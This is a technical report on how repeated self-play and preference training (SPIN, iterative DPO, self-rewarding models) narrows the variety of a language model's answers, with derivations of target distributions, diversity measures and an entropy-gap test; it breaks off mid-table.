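# Loss of output diversity over repeated rounds of self-play and preference training

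## The training loops and the distributions they aim at

Repeated preference training is a family of methods for fine-tuning a large language model in rounds, which most papers call "iterations", after its initial training on text. In each round, the model generates answers to a set of prompts, some procedure turns those answers into pairs of a better and a worse answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better ones more probable relative to the worse. The updated model starts the next round. Several of these methods come with a claim, and in some cases a proof, about the distribution over answers that the process converges to, called its target distribution. Researchers who tracked such models across rounds have often found narrowing, a fall in the variety of answers a model gives to the same prompt. Whether narrowing conflicts with a method's claim depends on the target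 distribution, which depends on the details of the update.

### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It builds the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

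where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens already written. Sampling means drawing each token in turn, so two samples for the same prompt usually differ. How much they differ is a property of the distribution. A model with 99% of its probability on one answer will repeat that answer nearly every time. The temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities during generation, also changes the variety of samples, but it leaves the trained model as it was.

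Supervised fine-tuning fits this distribution to a dataset of prompts and expected answers. The answers may come from human experts or from other language models, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, explain in their account of NVIDIA's software for such training. The loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to the dataset's answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

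The loss reaches its minimum when $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution that the dataset's answers come from. Suppose that 60% of the answers to some question are A and 40% are B. A model that always answers A gives B a probability of zero, so its loss on the B answers is infinite. The model with the lowest loss answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that fit the data perfectly would therefore reproduce its variety as well as its content.

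### DPO, the reference model and β

Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. The standard theory assumes a reward $r(x,y)$ that measures how good an answer is, and looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that in the original setting comes out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the trained model's own samples, of the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty was intended from the beginning partly to preserve diversity. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023)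 explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reference model reweighted by reward. Two answers with the same reward keep whatever ratio they had under the reference. If their rewards differ by 1 and the reference gave them equal probability, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as probable when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.1. The same formula can describe a mild adjustment or a near-total concentration on the best-scoring answers, depending on β and on the scale of the reward.

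Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches this solution without training a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, puts the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In that difference the awkward term $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

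$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

For each pair, the loss measures how much the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the reference model, and subtracts the same figure for the rejected answer. When training starts from the reference model, both figures are zero. Training then widens the gap between them, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. A smaller β means the probabilities have to move further from the reference to reflect the same strength of preference. The loss has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

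Because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, cite this weakness of pairwise losses as a reason for designing a different loss.

Original DPO runs once on a fixed set of preference pairs. The loops below repeat DPO or a close variant, and differ mainly in where the pairs come from.

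### SPIN

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and train it further on a supervised fine-tuning dataset. Each round starts with a model $p_t$ and runs as follows.

1. $p_t$ generates one answer to each prompt in the dataset.
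2. Nobody judges the answers. The dataset's answer is always the chosen one and the model's own answer is always the rejected one.
3. An update lowers the DPO loss on these pairs, with $p_t$ as the frozen reference.
4. The trained model becomes the generator and the reference of the next round. The dataset stays the same.

Chen and colleagues write λ where DPO has β. Their experiments use the logistic loss, which makes their formula the same as DPO's, but their theory also allows other convex, decreasing losses.

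They derive it differently, though. They describe a game between a main player, which tries to score the dataset's answers above the model's, and an opponent, which tries to generate answers that score highly. The opponent also incurs a KL penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from $p_t$. Its best reply is again a reweighting, $p_t$ times the exponential of the score divided by λ. Chen and colleagues then restrict the scores to the form $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$. The $p_\theta$ in the best score is then also the opponent's best reply, so the two steps of the game become one update of one network.

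The claimed target is the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. Intuitively, once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, chosen and rejected answers no longer differ systematically, so training can't lower the loss any further. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this under conditions on the loss and on what the model can represent.

The dataset in Chen and colleagues' experiments, Ultrachat200k, consists of dialogues that its makers produced with OpenAI's models, so the "data distribution" there is largely that of another language model, with whatever variety that has. The algorithm also uses only one dataset answer per prompt, which cannot show how varied the target is for that prompt. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues depart slightly from their own algorithm by adding the previous round's generated answers to the new ones, which doubles the training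 set from 50,000 pairs to 100,000. Some of the rejected answers therefore come from an older model than the reference.

### Iterative DPO with an outside judge

SPIN uses the same chosen answers in every round. In iterative DPO, the model usually generates both answers in a pair, and something outside the model determines which is better. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use a simple check of whether the final answer matches the known correct one.

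1. $p_t$ generates many solutions to each problem in a fixed training set.
2. The checker sorts them. Solutions with the right final answer supply the chosen half of the pairs, and solutions with a wrong one supply the rejected half.
3. A DPO update, with $p_t$ as both the starting point and the reference, trains the model on the pairs.
4. The trained model takes over as generator, starting point and reference. The problems and the checker stay the same.

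On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 for training, Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem in each of four rounds and formed 10 pairs per problem. They graded solutions only by the final answer, so different lines of reasoning counted as equally good if they reached the right number. If the model made no mistakes on a problem, that problem supplied no pairs for the round. For the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to still collect enough wrong solutions. They also added a term to the loss that directly raises the log probability of the chosen solution, divided by its length. This prevents a problem with the plain DPO loss, which can lower the probability of the chosen solution along with that of the rejected one.

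The name "iterative DPO" is older, and it covers loops that differ in what they carry forward. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, introduced it for a procedure that uses a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer. The language model writes four answers per prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Xu and colleagues then train on these new pairs and the original human preference pairs. They start both rounds from the same supervised model, so the data carries over but the updated weights do not. Pang and colleagues instead carry the weights forward and make fresh pairs each round.

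The claimed target for all of these loops is the one from DPO's theory, the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. For example, a reference model might give correct solution A to a problem 30% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time, and wrong solutions the remaining 60%. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, then the target gives A about 75%, B about 25%, and all the wrong solutions together less than 0.01%. The answers are less varied overall, as they should be, but the ratio between the two correct solutions is still three to one.

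The formula preserves the variety among correct solutions, but the loss on the training pairs does not enforce this. A checker never compares A with B and never prefers a wrong solution to a correct one, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap between correct and wrong solutions grows. A model that gave A nearly all the probability and B almost none could get a loss just as close to zero, as long as the probability of the wrong solutions fell even further than B's. The formula also holds for only one round at a time. When the newest model becomes the reference, the next round reweights a distribution that the previous round has already tilted.

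### Self-rewarding training

The third loop brings the judge inside. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, have the model grade its own answers.

1. A fixed helper model writes new prompts, and $p_t$ generates four answers to each.
2. $p_t$ also grades each answer on a scale up to 5. The highest-scoring answer is the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
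3. A DPO update starts from $p_t$, which in standard DPO also serves as the reference.
4. The trained model takes over both jobs, answering and grading. The next round uses further new prompts.

To grade an answer, the model receives a prompt with a rubric that awards one point each for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity, then writes a short justification followed by a score. Yuan and colleagues sample three gradings per answer and average them because the scores vary. Human judgement comes from the seed data, which consists of 3,200 human-written examples of answering instructions and 1,630 examples of grading, kept only where the order of the scores matched human rankings. Supervised training on this data produces $M_1$, and two rounds of DPO with β at 0.1 then produce $M_2$ and $M_3$.

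This loop's target is harder to write down because it changes between rounds. Within one round, it is again the reference distribution reweighted by reward, with the model's own score as the reward. In the next round, the updated model does the scoring, so the target changes. Yuan and colleagues regard this as the method's main attraction, since a frozen reward model cannot improve during training and theirs might. They don't give a limiting distribution or prove convergence, and they expect that the gains would probably saturate in practice.

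Another group of loops aims at the Nash equilibrium of a preference game, in which two models answer the same prompt and the one whose answer is preferred wins. Wu and colleagues seek this equilibrium, the distribution over answers that no other distribution beats more than half the time. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which changes the game and therefore its equilibrium.

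### What a target implies about variety

If a loop approaches its target, the diversity of its answers should approach the diversity of the target. This can be proved for at least one measure, entropy, which is the average negative log probability of a model's own samples. Lower entropy means a more concentrated distribution. When answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and entropy changes continuously with their probabilities. So if a sequence of models converges to a distribution, the models' entropy converges to the entropy of that distribution.

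A model that starts with more varied answers than its target has to narrow to match it, so narrowing alone is not a sign of failure. In the checker example, most of the lost variety was wrong solutions. Narrowing becomes a problem when it continues past the target's level of diversity. A model that does this has not converged, however well it scores on benchmarks. It might still turn back in a later round, and three or four rounds of training are too few to rule that out. Matching the target's diversity does not show that a model has converged, because two distributions can be equally varied but consist of different answers.

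Convergence guarantees for preference games also differ in which model they cover. Some apply to the average of the models from all rounds, while *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a method whose guarantee covers the last model. An average over rounds can be more varied than any single model in it, so the final model can be narrow even when a guarantee about the average holds.

SPIN is subject to the strictest version of the test because its target is fixed and does not depend on a reward or a grader. If a SPIN model's answers become less varied than the dataset over successive rounds, the model is moving away from the distribution it should match in theory. Showing this requires measuring the variety of a dataset that has only one answer per prompt.

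## How diversity is measured, and how the measures mislead

Researchers measure the variety of a model's answers either from the probabilities the model assigns them or from the texts alone. Text-based measures compare several answers to the same prompt, so they cannot be used on a dataset like SPIN's, which has one answer per prompt. The entropy gap is calculated from probabilities and needs only one answer per prompt.

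### Entropy per answer and per token

For a prompt $x$, the entropy of a model's answers is

$$H(p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_j-\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\Big].$$

In the second form, an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. A model that is equally likely to give any of 20 answers has an entropy of $\ln 20$, about 3.0 nats, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

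Dividing the entropy per answer by the average number of tokens in an answer gives the entropy per token, and the two can move in opposite directions. If answers average 50 tokens at 0.6 nats per token in one round and 100 tokens at 0.4 in the next, entropy per token falls by a third while entropy per answer rises from 30 nats to 40.

Both versions require access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often give only in part. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) had to compute the token entropy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Mitchell's alternative estimate needs only the text. For a document of $n$ words, it is $n\log_2 n/\sum_i\Lambda_i$, where $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at position $i$ that has not already occurred in the document. The estimate is low when a document repeats itself. It is too high for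 short texts, because the early positions have little earlier text to match, so Mitchell used only the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter ones. It also measures repetition within a document, not similarity between answers.

The text-based estimate correlated positively with token entropy across documents written by GPT-4o. On 80 documents written by Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Mitchell attributes this to the topics, since Llama's token entropy differed by up to 7 bits between topics but was nearly constant within each one. Average entropy can therefore reflect how familiar the prompts are, so comparisons between rounds need to use the same prompts.

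### Wording, meaning and method

Distinct-n is the usual measure of lexical diversity:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-word sequences in the set}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-word sequences in the set}}.$$

Take four solutions to the question of what 12 tickets cost at 15 dollars each:

- A: Ten tickets cost 150, two cost 30, total 180.
- B: 150 for ten plus 30 for two makes 180.
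- C: Add 30 to 150 and you get 180 dollars.
- D: Six tickets cost 90, six cost 90, total 180.

A, B and C use the same method, splitting the 12 tickets into ten and two. D splits them into six and six. If numbers count as words, each solution has nine words and eight two-word sequences. Together, the four solutions have 19 different words out of 36, so distinct-1 is 0.53, and 29 different two-word sequences out of 32, so distinct-2 is 0.91.

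A and B use the same method but share no two-word sequences, so their distinct-2 score is 16/16, or 1.00. A and D use different methods but similar wording, and their score is 13/16, or 0.81. Distinct-2 is therefore higher for the pair that uses the same method than for the pair that uses different ones.

Embedding diversity is meant to capture meaning. An encoder, a separate neural network, turns each answer into a vector $e_i$, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when the encoder represents the answers as alike. For $N$ answers,

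$$D_{\text{emb}}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

The similarities depend on the encoder, so this example uses invented values of 0.95 between any two of A, B and C, and 0.75 between D and each of the others. The six similarities average 0.85, so the embedding diversity is 0.15. The pair A and B scores 0.05 and the pair A and D scores 0.25, which is the opposite of their order under distinct-2.

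These values assume an encoder that represents a solution's method. A general-purpose encoder could easily put D closest to A, because the two are worded so similarly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, added an encoder for program code when measuring diversity on coding tasks and also compared the programs' syntax trees.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities but expresses diversity as an effective number of different answers. It takes the $N\times N$ matrix of cosine similarities, divides it by $N$, and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one:

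$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all the answers are identical and $N$ when the similarity between any two different answers is zero. With the invented similarities, the four ticket solutions have a score of about 1.5.

Some measures suit only particular tasks. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024; a different Wu from the one behind *Self-Play Preference Optimization*), a study of iterative training, introduces a measure for maths problems called distinct equations, which is the share of different equations among all those extracted from a set of solutions. If A, B and C each yield 150 + 30 = 180 and D yields 90 + 90 = 180, the set scores 2/4. The pair A and B scores 1/2 and the pair A and D scores 2/2, so the pair that uses different methods scores higher. The measure is sensitive to notation, though. If one solution writes 30 +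 150 and the extraction does not put the terms in a standard order, the same step counts as a new equation.

A broader approach is to sort answers into categories of method, by hand or with another language model, and compute the category entropy $-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c$, where $s_c$ is the share of answers in category $c$. For the ticket solutions, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 0.56 nats, against a maximum of 0.69 for two categories. The result depends on how fine the categories are. If "splitting the tickets into groups" were one category, all four solutions would fall into it and the entropy would be zero.

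Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, also measures diversity indirectly, because a model that repeats itself gains little from further attempts. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models from the Olmo 3 family on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The Think model, which writes out its reasoning first, solved 87.7% at the first attempt and 95.7% within 16 attempts. The Instruct model started lower, at 81.2%, but reached 98.2%. Pass@k also depends on ability, since a model can write 16 quite different programs that are all wrong.

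### Token, surface and method levels

Lexical and semantic measures can also disagree on trained models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. Embedding diversity averaged 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 for the final Think model. On story-writing prompts it fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a length-corrected version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise could be because the base model repeats phrases within a story more often. Distinct-n counts repetition within and between answers together, so a model that repeats itself less within each story can score higher even if its stories become more alike.

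Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, separated the levels more explicitly. They trained models to propose technical improvements, partly on records of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The proposals fall into five categories: system, optimizer, architecture, attention and loss function. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 50 steps using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average across several answers to the same prompt. They then measured how the model had changed from the supervised model at the token level, in surface wording and in the method proposed.

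| Level | Measure | Change after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token entropy | −8.4% |
| Surface | Distinct-2 | −3.5% |
| Method | Category entropy | −24.3% |
| Method | Number of categories among eight proposals | −18.4% |

On average, the largest category made up 3.9 of every eight proposals before GRPO and 5.1 after. The model still varied its wording but more often proposed changes to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different positions in a text.

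Token entropy can also fall while category entropy rises. Zou and colleagues designed a training method that reduces the reward for categories that tend to score well. It lowered token entropy by 19.1%, over twice as much as GRPO did, but raised category entropy by 6.4%. Token entropy was therefore a poor guide to the range of ideas, at least on this test.

The test used only 28 prompts, with eight samples for each. On a second public test, about speeding up a compiler, GRPO reduced the average number of categories among eight proposals only from 4.6 to 4.4. The exact percentages from the first test may not carry over to other tasks or to repeated preference training.

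There is a simple reason to expect token entropy to miss changes of method. If every answer $y$ belongs to exactly one method $m$, the entropy per answer splits into two parts:

$$H(y\mid x)=H(m\mid x)+H(y\mid m,x).$$

The total entropy of a model's proposals is the entropy over methods plus the entropy over wordings for a given method. With five categories of method, the first part can't exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 nats. A 25-token proposal at 2 nats per token has a total entropy of 50 nats. If the model lost all its variety of method but kept the same variety of wording, total entropy would fall by at most about 3%.

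### Length, set size and temperature

Distinct-n falls as answers get longer, even if word choice stays the same. Psycholinguists had this problem when measuring children's vocabulary, because every further word adds to the total, but only a word the child has not already used adds to the number of different words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that Distinct scores drop sharply with sentence length in sets of 2,000 sentences, both for film subtitles and for artificial text drawn from a fixed word distribution.

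Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words with the number of different words to expect from random text of the same size. If each of $C$ words comes from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words, a given word is absent with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$. The expected number of different words is therefore $V$ times one minus that probability, and for a set with $N$ different words

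$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\Big[1-\big(\tfrac{V-1}{V}\big)^{C}\Big]}.$$

Real text uses some words far more than others, but Liu and colleagues assume that its expected number of distinct words is roughly proportional to the number expected if every word were equally likely. On ten dialogue systems, EAD agreed better than distinct-1 with human ratings of diversity. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. On Twitter data, EAD still declined as text got longer.

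The correction also does little for small sets. With $V$ at 30,522, the value Liu and colleagues used for their artificial text, 2,000 ten-word sentences (20,000 words) give a denominator of about 14,700. Fifty 50-word solutions (2,500 words) give about 2,400, only 4% below the word count, so EAD is almost the same as distinct-1.

Set size affects distinct-n in the same way as length. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem and measured the diversity of the correct and incorrect ones separately. As accuracy rises, the correct set grows, which can by itself lower that set's distinct-n.

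For example, suppose a model has 20 equally likely correct solutions to a problem. Each solution has 50 words, and no word occurs twice within or across solutions. Any two different solutions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Training raises the model's accuracy from 20% to 80% but leaves the correct solutions equally likely. About 10 of 50 samples are correct before training, and about 40 after. In a set of $m$ correct answers, the expected number of different solutions is $20(1-0.95^m)$, and dividing this by $m$ gives the expected distinct-n.

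| Measure | 10 correct answers | 40 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different solutions | 8.0 | 17.4 |
| Distinct-n | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| EAD, single words | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Vendi score | about 2.2 | about 2.7 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Distinct-n falls by almost half even though the range of solutions has not narrowed, because a larger sample contains more repeats. EAD also falls. The count of different solutions and the Vendi score rise because a larger sample includes more of the 20 solutions. Embedding diversity does not change, because it is an average over pairs and the chance that two random correct answers are the same solution is 1 in 20 at either size. Other averages over pairs are also unaffected by sample size. Comparing equal numbers of answers fixes the problem for the remaining measures. For example, a random 10 of the 40 answers would again have a distinct-n of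 0.80.

The distinct-equations measure is also a proportion, so, like distinct-n, it tends to fall as the set of answers grows. As accuracy rises, there are more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, so set size alone would lower measured diversity among correct answers and raise it among incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that diversity fell among both, which set size alone can't explain.

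Log probabilities need a different adjustment. In the example, each correct solution has a probability of 0.01 before training and 0.04 after it, so the average negative log probability of correct answers drops from 4.6 to 3.2 nats. The drop is due entirely to the higher accuracy. Adding the log of the accuracy gives the entropy among correct answers, which is 3.0 nats both before and after training.

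Measuring diversity among correct answers alone is still useful, since it shows how much of the loss of diversity comes from removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues did this with embedding diversity. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity from the base model remained among correct answers, while on HumanEval less than 10% did. They could only include problems with at least two correct answers, and a more accurate model has more such problems, so two rounds are easier to compare on the problems that qualify in both.

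Sampling temperature is the most obvious thing to hold constant. Pang and colleagues raised theirs partway through training, so the diversity of their training samples before and after that point is not comparable. But even a constant temperature can distort the size of a change in diversity. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, either "yes" or "no", and at a temperature of 1 it answers "yes" 60% of the time in one round and 90% in the next. The chance that two samples differ falls from 48% to 18%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 99%, and the chance that two samples differ falls from 43% to 2%.

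Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, both below 1. Sampling at these temperatures shows how varied the answers are in ordinary use, but it can exaggerate how much training changed the underlying distribution.

### The entropy gap

None of the measures above shows whether a model is less varied than its target. The entropy gap compares the two directly. Write $p^*$ for the target distribution. The model's log loss on answers from the target is

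$$L(p^*\|p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the entropy gap is

$$G=L(p^*\|p_\theta)-H(p_\theta).$$

The log loss and the entropy both average minus the log of the model's probability, the first over answers from the target and the second over the model's own answers. If the model equals the target, both averages are over the same distribution, so the gap between them is zero. A gap that differs from zero by more than sampling error therefore shows that the model has not reached the target. If answers have a maximum length, the gap also approaches zero along any sequence of models that converges to the target, so a gap that stays away from zero round after round shows that the models are not converging to it.

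The log loss needs just one target answer per prompt, averaged over many prompts, so the test also works for SPIN.

The gap also contains some information about narrowing. The log loss equals the target's own entropy plus the KL divergence from the model to the target, so

$$G=\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\theta)+H(p^*)-H(p_\theta).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so if the model has less entropy than its target, the gap must be positive and at least as large as the difference in entropy. A zero or negative gap therefore means that the model has at least as much entropy as its target.

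A positive gap between log loss and entropy does not prove narrowing. Suppose the target answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. A model that answers A 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a log loss of 0.98, so its gap is 0.66. A model that answers A 40% of the time is exactly as varied as the target, but it still has a gap of 0.08 because it gives B the higher probability.

The gap between a model's log loss and its entropy can be zero even when the model has not converged to the target. A model that answers A and B equally often gives each a probability of one half, so its log loss is 0.69 nats whatever the target is. Its entropy is also 0.69 nats, so the gap is zero even if the target always answers A.

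Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use the same two quantities. They call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on human text. They subtract log loss from entropy, the reverse of the order used in this report, so a model with too little entropy has a negative error in their paper and a positive gap here. They tested four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters.

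Most of the base models they tested had too much entropy, which rose as the generated text got longer. Their explanation is that a model sometimes produces an unusual token, which then becomes part of its input and makes the following tokens less predictable. A model may therefore already have a gap when it starts a training loop, and some loss of diversity could bring it closer to the target. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy.

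Cao and colleagues also found that sampling at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the excess entropy of base models but raised their log loss on human text. Some temperature would close the gap completely, so a gap of zero doesn't show that a model matches human text. For a fixed target, the change in log loss between rounds equals the change in KL divergence, because the target's entropy stays the same. If the gap closes while log loss rises, the model is moving away from the target by that measure.

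The model's samples for this test have to be drawn at a temperature of 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, so that they come from the distribution it was trained to produce. Lower temperatures favour the model's more likely answers, so averaging minus the log probability over those samples underestimates the entropy. For example, a model that matches the 60/40 target exactly answers A 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The average is then 0.64 nats instead of 0.67, so the test shows a positive gap even though the model matches the target.

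Computing both terms with the sharpened probabilities doesn't help, because the test then applies to a different distribution from the one in the convergence claim. Cutting off unlikely tokens is worse, because it can make the log loss infinite. Top-p sampling at 0.95, which Karouzos and colleagues used, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and drops the rest. Any target answer containing a dropped token then has probability zero.

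The target answers should also be ones the model has not trained on. SPIN reuses the same dataset answers every round, and a model that has memorized them would have a low log loss on them even if it had moved away from the distribution they came from.

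## SPIN: the convergence theorem and the trained models

Chen and colleagues use two theorems to support their claim that SPIN converges. Theorem 5.2 states that training can stop at the data distribution and, for a suitable β, nowhere else. Theorem 5.4 gives the exact result of one round under ideal conditions. Neither theorem covers many rounds, where the outcome depends on β. At the value Chen and colleagues used for three of their four rounds, each exact update would leave the model further from the data distribution.

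### Where training can stop

Write $p_t$ for the model at the start of a round, $y$ for a dataset answer and $y'$ for an answer sampled from $p_t$. The loss for the round is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Theorem 5.2 has two assumptions. The function $\ell$ has to be convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, which is true of the logistic loss and several other common ones. Some setting of the model's parameters also has to reproduce $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. Chen and colleagues then prove that

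- if $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, no model has a lower loss than $p_t$ itself, whatever β is;
- if $p_t\neq p_{\text{data}}$, there is some β at which another model has a lower loss than $p_t$.

A matching model can't improve because its answers and the dataset's come from the same distribution, so any pair of answers is equally likely in either order. If a new model's scores favour the chosen answer by $u$, swapping the two answers changes that margin to $-u$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(-u)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss of an unchanged model.

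For a model that doesn't match the data, Chen and colleagues compare the loss of leaving the model unchanged with the loss of replacing it with $p_{\text{data}}$. The two losses are equal at β = 0. As β rises from zero, the loss for $p_{\text{data}}$ changes at a rate of $\ell'(0)$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the data and the model, one in each direction. This rate is negative, so $p_{\text{data}}$ has the lower loss when β is small enough. The proof therefore works for β below a threshold that depends on the current model.

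If a prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40% in the data and 70% and 30% under the model, the threshold for β with the logistic loss is just over 2. At β = 5, which Chen and colleagues used in their last round, moving the model all the way to the data distribution raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.82. The proof does not cover this case, but its conclusion still holds, because a shorter move in the same direction lowers the loss at any β, provided that the model can represent the distributions in between. The restriction to a suitable β therefore looks like a limit of the proof more than of the method.

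The more serious limit is that training does not necessarily reach a point where it can stop. A pencil balanced on its tip will stay there if nothing disturbs it, but a falling pencil never ends up in that position. Chen and colleagues rely on Theorem 5.4 for their claim that the process "naturally converges" to the data distribution.

### Exact updates, repeated

Theorem 5.4 is for the logistic loss only. It assumes that the round ends at the global minimum of the expected loss and that the model can represent the result. The next model is then

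$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The proof handles one pair of answers at a time. The answer $y$ is chosen and $y'$ rejected with a frequency proportional to $a=p_{\text{data}}(y)\,p_t(y')$, and the reverse happens with a frequency proportional to $b=p_{\text{data}}(y')\,p_t(y)$. The total logistic loss over both orders is lowest when the score of $y$ exceeds the score of $y'$ by $\log(a/b)$. Every pair meets this condition if each answer's score is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus a constant. The result is the reweighting from DPO's theory, with $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ as the reward.

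Chen and colleagues point out that the update raises the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often. The direction is right, but the size of the step also matters. They note that a smaller β produces a larger step, and they recommend raising β near the end of training for stability. They don't work out when a step becomes too large.

That takes one more line of algebra, which is not in their paper. For two answers A and B, define the model's error as

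$$d_t=\log\frac{p_t(A)}{p_t(B)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(A)}{p_{\text{data}}(B)}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the update for A and subtracting the same expression for B removes the normalizing constant and leaves

$$d_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)d_t.$$

Every round multiplies the error by the same factor. Exact updates converge from an arbitrary starting point only if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which requires β > 1/2. At β = 1, the model reaches the data distribution in a single round and later rounds change nothing. When β is above 1, the model approaches the data distribution gradually from one side. When β is between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots by less each round, and when β is below 1/2, it overshoots by more each round.

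In the example, the first answer starts at 70% and should go to 60%:

| β | Factor | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 2.7% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
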